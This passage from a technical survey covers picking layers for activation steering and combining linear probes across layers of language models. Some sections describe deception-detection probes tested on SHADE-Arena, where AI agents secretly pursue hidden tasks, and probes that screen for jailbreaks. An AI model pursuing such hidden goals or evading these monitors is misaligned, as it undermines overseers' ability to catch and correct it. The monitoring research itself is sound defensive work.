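Using steering trials to pick the best fixed layer improved on LayerNavigator by 4.1 points, and predicting a layer for each prompt added another 1.7. The 4.1-point gain is slightly too large because the researchers chose the fixed layer using the test questions. The 1.7-point gain is more convincing because the predictor wasn't chosen that way. In another model, Aya-Expanse-8B, steering at LayerNavigator's top-ranked layer slightly lowered the probability of the matching answer for three of the six traits.

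Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with the main TopoSteer variant on their own five models. Choosing layers for each prompt gave a higher average probability than TopoSteer (81.3% versus 78.9%) but slightly higher perplexity. It also did better than the unit-length variant in every model except Qwen2.5-3B. For questions with one-word answers, running all six traits took an average of 15.9 minutes, versus 8.4 for TopoSteer, so avoiding steering trials saved about 7.5 minutes.

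### Attention to a concept prefix

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan instead used attention to score layers in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (February 2026). They used 400 prompts asking for the model's thoughts on a general statement. Half began with a prefix that activates a concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, they measured how strongly a token near the end of the prompt attended to the prefix. They used a permutation test with 500 shuffles to determine when that attention was unusually high. A layer's score is how often this happened, averaged over its attention heads and the prompts.

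The method scores the layers without steering trials, but it requires access to the attention weights and a prefix that reliably produces the concept. The researcher still has to tune the steering strength and judge the replies.

The full method steered Llama-3.1-8B toward about 95% of 512 concepts, including fears, moods and areas of expertise, while earlier methods succeeded with fewer than half. Most of this improvement came from changing how the researchers built the vectors. Choosing a better token at each layer raised the success rate from 49% to 78%, and using the amount of attention as a training label raised it above 90%. These figures therefore give little evidence about whether the score finds good layers.

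Davarmanesh and colleagues tested the choice of layers on only 25 of the concepts. Steering at the highest-scoring layers worked for many more concepts than steering at the lowest-scoring ones. But in Llama-3.1-8B the scores were near zero in the first and last few layers, so avoiding both ends of the network might have worked as well. The researchers did not compare the highest-scoring layers with random middle layers. Steering at all the layers gave the best result in that model, and steering at about 70 of 80 gave the best result in Llama-3.3-70B. These results support using the score to exclude layers more than using it to find a single best one.

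### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on how expensive it is to judge the model's replies and how many labelled examples are available.

| Situation | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| The behavior shows up in short answers that a program can score | Steer at every layer, at several strengths, and set a limit on damage |
| Replies are long or expensive to judge | Use scores to make a shortlist, then run trials on those layers |
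| There are contrast pairs but no labelled test questions | Use LayerNavigator to suggest a layer, and compare a small sample of steered and unsteered replies by hand |
| There are several hundred labelled examples, and the prompts vary widely | Find the best fixed layer first, then train a predictor and keep it only if it does better on new prompts |
| A prefix produces the concept, but there are no contrast pairs | Build pairs by adding and removing the prefix, and use attention scores to exclude layers |

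A shortlist might contain LayerNavigator's top layer, TopoSteer's top layer, one layer in the middle of the network and two in the last quarter. If the behavior depends on one particular next token, logit lens accuracy can suggest another candidate. Testing five layers at three strengths on 50 prompts requires 750 steered replies, compared with 4,800 for every layer of a 32-layer model. The test also needs 50 unsteered replies for comparison, because even the best layer on the shortlist may be worse than no steering. If the effect is still rising at the edge of the tested layers, the next few layers are worth testing too.

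## Using several layers instead of one

A researcher who only wants to detect a concept can use several layers at once. They can train one probe on the activations of several layers joined into a long vector, or train a separate probe at each layer and combine the scores by averaging them or training a second classifier. A more elaborate method classifies the path that an example's activations take through the network. The first two methods use separate weights for each layer, so they work even when the concept's direction changes with depth.

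### Joining the activations of several layers

Concatenation places the activations of $L$ layers end to end and trains one linear probe on the result:

$$s = w \cdot [h_1; h_2; \dots; h_L] + b = \sum_\ell w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b .$$

The probe has a separate block of weights $w_\ell$ for each layer but learns all the blocks together, so it can use differences between layers. For example, if $w_{20} = -w_{12}$ and the other blocks are zero, the score depends only on what layers 13 to 20 added to the residual stream.

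In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared probes on concatenated layers with probes on single layers in six models. The probes used activations at the last token of a prompt to predict whether the model would need a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine. The researchers labelled each task by whether the model failed it without tools, then trained the probes on 900 tasks and tested them on 2,250. The table shows AUROC.

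| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

The concatenated probe beat the better of the two single-layer probes by 0.024 to 0.033 in every model. But the single-layer probes used fixed layers, the middle and the last, and a sweep might have found a better single layer.

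The penalty on large weights may also have favored concatenation, since the paper gives one default strength for all its probes. If 29 layers carry the same signal, a concatenated probe can spread each weight evenly across them and produce the same score with 1/29 of the penalty. The same penalty strength therefore restricts a single-layer probe much more. Making the penalty ten times stronger lowered the AUROC of the all-layer probes by 0.002 to 0.022, so part of their advantage might disappear if each probe had its own tuned penalty.

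Overfitting is the main risk of concatenating layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had 663,552 inputs, or 737 per training example, but it still worked because the regularization penalty was strong. With the weakest penalty tested, AUROC fell by 0.010 to 0.031, depending on the model. Cutting the training set to 90 tasks lowered AUROC from 0.936 to 0.826 in Llama-3.3-70B.

Searching for the best set of layers can also overstate the probe's accuracy, because there are so many sets to choose from. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy, searched combinations of MLP layers and kept the set whose probe was most accurate. That set had 9 layers in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Gemma-2-9B. Even ten candidate layers give 1,023 possible sets. If the sets had independent errors, the measured accuracy of the best one would exceed its true accuracy by about 3.2 standard errors on average, compared with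 1.5 for the best of ten single layers. The sets overlap, so the real inflation is smaller, but an untouched test set is still more important here than in a single-layer sweep.

Concatenation adds little computation at run time because the model computes the activations anyway. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe needs about 1.3 million arithmetic operations per token, while the model needs roughly 140 billion. Sun, Liu and colleagues measured an added delay of less than 0.7 milliseconds per task in all six models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for probes that screen conversations with Anthropic's models for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Those probes score the reply while the model writes it, and during training the researchers average the scores over a sliding window of tokens. However, a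 multi-layer probe has to wait for the deepest layer it reads, so it cannot raise an alarm as early as a probe at layer 12.

### Averaging the scores of separate probes

The researcher can instead train each layer's probe separately and average the results:

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell (w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Averaging the outputs of linear probes trained on separate layers also gives a weighted sum of all the activations, and it takes about as much computation as a single probe on the concatenated layers. But each probe is trained on only one layer, so the average cannot overfit to relations between layers.

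Averaging helps to the extent that the layers make different mistakes. Suppose every layer's score separates the class averages by $k$ standard deviations, and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $L$ scores then separates them by

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/L}}$$

standard deviations. With $k = 1.5$, each layer has an AUROC of 0.86. Averaging six layers raises this to 0.92 if $\rho = 0.5$ but only to 0.87 if $\rho = 0.9$. Neighboring layers share most of their content, so widely spaced layers are likely to help more than adjacent ones.

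In *Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study of deception detection, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained a linear probe at each of six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and averaged across the layers with a training loss below 0.6. Always guessing 50% gives a loss of about 0.69 on balanced data, so this cutoff drops only probes that have learned almost nothing. In the final probes every layer passed, with a highest loss of 0.51, so the researchers averaged all six.

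Their score also compares two possible replies. After the text they want to check, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's answer, once with a reply that would hide a lie and once with one that would admit it. If $s_\ell$ is the probe's score at layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers kept, the final score is

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big[\sigma(s_\ell(x_{\text{hide}})) - \sigma(s_\ell(x_{\text{admit}}))\big].$$

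The subtraction removes whatever the context adds to both scores. It also requires the model to process a short extra text for each reply.

This formula averages probabilities rather than the raw scores inside $\sigma$, which matters when one layer's score is extreme. If five layers have a raw score of −1 and the sixth has a score of 10, the average raw score is 0.83, which indicates deception. The average probability is only 0.39, because no layer can contribute more than 1. Averaging raw scores allows one very confident layer to determine the result, which helps only if its confidence is justified.

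Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where AI agents perform an ordinary task while some of them also pursue a hidden one. For the model Kimi K3, the averaged linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89. Replacing each linear probe with a small neural network, while keeping the same layers and token, raised this to 0.94, so that gain came from the classifier. Two probes that used all six layers jointly reached 0.98, but they also used many more tokens, and the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. On the other larger models, all four methods were within 0.05 of each other. The joint probes also have far more parameters to train. One of them, a small transformer, has 8.1 million for Kimi K3, compared with 43,014 for the six linear probes combined. The researchers trained on about 153,000 transcripts.

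The main comparison in that study has no single-layer probe, so it does not show how much averaging helped. A fair baseline would choose one layer with a rule like that of Bajwa and Poesio, who used cross-validation on training data alone.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) did make this comparison in *HalluTracer*, but for truthfulness rather than deception. Across six models and three sets of true and false statements, averaging the raw scores of all layers worked better than using one layer selected on training data. But each probe read a single attention head, which typically has 128 entries, instead of the whole residual stream. A probe on one layer therefore had much less information to use than in most of the studies above, which probably made averaging more useful.

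### Averaging scores and averaging vectors

Averaging the probes' scores is sound when directions differ between layers, but averaging the direction vectors is not. The first method multiplies each vector by the activation from its own layer. The second builds one vector, $\bar w = \frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell w_\ell$, and applies it to some layer $m$:

$$\bar w \cdot h_m = \frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell w_\ell \cdot h_m .$$

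Every term except $\ell = m$ now applies a direction to a layer it was not fitted to.

Suppose eight layers have mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. Their average has a length of $1/\sqrt 8$, and its dot product with any one of them is $1/8$. The cosine between the average and each direction is therefore

$$\frac{1/8}{1/\sqrt 8} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 8} \approx 0.35 .$$

Suppose the classes are three standard deviations apart at every layer and activations scatter equally in all directions. Each layer's own probe then has an AUROC of 0.98, while the average of the eight layers' vectors has an AUROC of only 0.77 at each layer. Averaging the eight probes' scores gives at least 0.98, and more if the layers' errors differ.

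Averaging the vectors works even worse when the direction changes sign between layers. If the direction is $(1, 0)$ at one layer and $(-1, 0)$ at the next, the average vector is zero and detects nothing. Averaging the probes' scores still works, because each probe uses the correct sign for its own layer.

Averaging vectors does less harm when the directions are similar. If every pair has a cosine of $c$, the average has a cosine of

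$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (L-1)c}{L}}$$

with each of them. For eight layers, that is 0.91 when $c = 0.8$ and 0.75 when $c = 0.5$. Averaging vectors within a stable block can therefore be reasonable, but a cosine matrix should come first. The same applies to a push over a range of layers, which should use each layer's own vector.

### Learning how much each layer should count

Equal weights seem wasteful if some layers are better than others. When the classes have normally distributed scores with the same covariance, the best weights for a set of per-layer scores are

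$$a = \Sigma^{-1} g,$$

where $g$ lists the gap between the class averages at each layer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the scores within the classes. The possible gain is often small, though. Suppose two layers have independent errors and separate the classes by 2 and 1 standard deviations. The better layer alone has an AUROC of 0.921, the plain average has 0.933, and the best weights, 2 to 1, give 0.943.

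The weights also have to come from limited data, and for 32 layers, $\Sigma$ contains 528 variances and covariances. Guo and colleagues found that, on held-out examples, the plain average kept at least 91.7% of the separation that learned weights achieved, and the AUROCs differed by at most 0.0072. Their analysis suggests that the differences between layers mostly repeat what the average already captures. With less training data, the learned weights performed worse unless the researchers regularized the covariance estimate, which brought the results close to those of the plain average.

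Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used a more flexible version:

1. Train a predictor of the concept at each layer.
2. Extract one or more concept vectors of length 1 from each predictor.
3. Project each layer's activation onto that layer's vectors.
4. Join the projections from all layers into one short list.
5. Train a second predictor on these lists.

For a 32-layer model with 4,096 entries per layer, the second predictor has 32 inputs with one vector per layer, compared with 131,072 if the layers are concatenated. Beaglehole and colleagues tried linear methods and recursive feature machines (RFMs) for both stages. An RFM is a nonlinear method that repeatedly fits a predictor and finds the directions that most affect its output. The table shows accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B on tests for hallucinations, with the same method in both stages. The concept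 vectors in the second row came from the first row's question-answering data. The last row is a six-way classification of questions that tend to cause hallucinations.

| Data | Logistic regression, best layer | Logistic regression, combined | RFM, best layer | RFM, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 92.8% | 93.5% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| HaluEval, general | 71.0% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
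| FAVA | 57.8% | 61.4% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 67.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% | 64.5% |

Combining layers helped on the first three tests, usually by 1 to 5 percentage points. The 10.8-point gain for logistic regression on general HaluEval data probably overstates the benefit. The single-layer probe had an F1 score of only 0.244 there, which suggests it missed most of the hallucinations, and a lower cut-off might have raised its score. On HaluEval-Wild, the best single layer scored higher with both methods, but the reported uncertainties of 5 to 9 points are too large to tell whether the difference is real.

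If the per-layer probes fit the training examples perfectly, all their scores on those examples look excellent, and a second predictor trained on those scores cannot learn which layers work on new text. This overfitting is easy to miss. Scoring the training examples by cross-validation prevents it, because each score then comes from a probe that was not trained on that example. At run time, a linear second predictor adds only a few dozen multiplications, while an RFM adds more because it compares each new example with the training examples.

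### Classifying the path through the layers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, a paper from March 2026, proposed classifying how activations change instead of where they are. For each token $t$ and layer $\ell$, they compute the displacement

$$d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell+1} - h_{t,\ell},$$

which is what one layer adds to the stream. They list the displacements in order, through all the layers for the first token, then all the layers for the second, and so on. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory, processes the list and outputs the probability that an answer is correct. A text of 100 tokens in a 32-layer model gives 3,200 steps.

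The researchers also tried simpler measures of the path, such as the length of each displacement and how sharply the path turned. None consistently separated correct from incorrect answers across tests, even though the researchers used the correct answers to look for rules.

The LSTM was more accurate on data sets not used in training than a linear probe applied to the last token at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For eight different training sets, the LSTM's average accuracy on the other data sets was 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points higher, with a mean gain of 5.7 points.

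The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, was 96.9% accurate on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, while the LSTM trained on BoolQ reached only 85.1%. A classifier trained on other data rarely beats one trained on the task by so much, so something about the format of the BoolQ test may have helped the ARC-Challenge LSTM. Without BoolQ, the gain from training on ARC-Challenge falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

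The LSTM uses more layers and more tokens than the probe and, unlike the probe, is nonlinear. The table gives the average accuracy on unseen data sets for the versions that help separate the effects of these differences.

| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer, last token | 70.5% | 71.0% | 65.1% |
| LSTM, displacements of one layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% | – |
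| LSTM, displacements of all layers, last token | 73.7% | 76.1% | – |
| Network that ignores order, all displacements | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| LSTM, all displacements | 79.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| LSTM, all raw activations | 83.6% | 76.6% | 69.9% |

Using more layers seems to help. An LSTM that used every layer, but only the last token, beat the linear probe by 3 to 5 points. An LSTM that used one layer did not beat the probe, which suggests that a stronger classifier is not enough. But the one-layer LSTM was given only what that layer added, while the linear probe used the whole activation. A fairer control would give the LSTM the raw activations of one layer.

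The order of the steps may matter too, since the LSTM beat the network that ignores order by 4 to 6 points. But the gap could also arise because that network averages over all steps, so every token and layer counts equally, while an LSTM can give more weight to the end of the text. Training the same LSTM on shuffled steps would test whether order matters.

The evidence that displacements are better than raw activations is weak. Raw activations did better than displacements after training on ARC-Challenge, about equally well after ARC-Easy and worse after OpenBookQA. In a separate test, Damirchi and colleagues trained on one set of toxic texts and tested on another in four models. The LSTM on raw activations beat the linear probe by 2 to 18 points, but switching to displacements changed accuracy by −1.2 to +2.2 points.

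A poor choice of layer explains only a little of the linear probe's disadvantage. Choosing the best layer from the second half of the network raised the probe's average accuracy over all nine data sets by 0.9, 1.4 and 2.1 points for the three training sets in the table. The LSTM beat the middle-layer probe on the same average by 8.6, 5.3 and 11.3 points. The study did not test a linear probe on the concatenated activations of all layers. Each displacement is a difference between two of those activations, so such a probe could use any fixed weighted sum of the displacements at the same token. If it matched the LSTM restricted to the last token, that LSTM's gain would come from reading more layers, and there would be no need to describe the activations as a path.

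The LSTM also needs the most compute of these methods. It has 4.76 million parameters, and a simple implementation took 10.5 milliseconds, adding about 16% to the language model's 64. The researchers expect a better implementation to be much faster. The LSTM's size also makes it more prone to overfitting, which would not show up in its performance on familiar data. The network that ignores order was slightly more accurate than the LSTM on ARC-Easy (89.9% versus 89.1%) but 3.6 percentage points less accurate on the other data sets.

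### When one layer is enough

One layer is enough when its probe already does nearly as well as possible on hard validation data. It is also enough when the problem is the training examples, as it was for the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues. A single layer also suits a monitor that must raise an alarm before the model finishes processing a token.

Several layers are worth trying when the best layer changes from one data set to another, or when there is too little data to choose one with confidence. Averaging about six linear probes from evenly spaced layers is a good first attempt, because it takes little compute and doesn't require fitting weights for the layers. The researcher can compare this average with the best single layer on the same validation examples, and try concatenation or learned weights only if there are enough examples to tune the penalty. Reading more layers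 can also improve results on new kinds of data, as it generally did for the lie probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, but this needs a separate test.

Averaging can also include layers whose probes have learned the wrong concept. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, Poulis and colleagues' probes for city facts were inverted on negated statements. Six layers spread from 30% to 90% of that model's depth would include one of these, layer 10. If all six scores were equally strong and one were inverted, the average would keep only two-thirds of the gap between true and false negated statements. Filtering layers by training loss would not remove layer 10, because its probe fits the affirmative training statements almost perfectly. Each layer therefore has to pass tests such as negation before its score is included in the average.

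A multi-layer score is harder to interpret than a single direction. A researcher can add or ablate one vector at one layer and see whether the model's behavior changes. A multi-layer score uses a different vector at every layer, and changing an early activation also changes all the later ones, so the layers' contributions are hard to test separately.

The learned weights do not show where the model represents the concept either. If two layers give identical scores, putting all the weight on either one or splitting it evenly produces the same predictions, and the penalty determines the split. This is a reason for caution with studies such as *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, which locate information by the layer with the most weight. Saving each layer's score along with the combined score at least shows whether an alarm came from the whole network or from only one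 or two layers.
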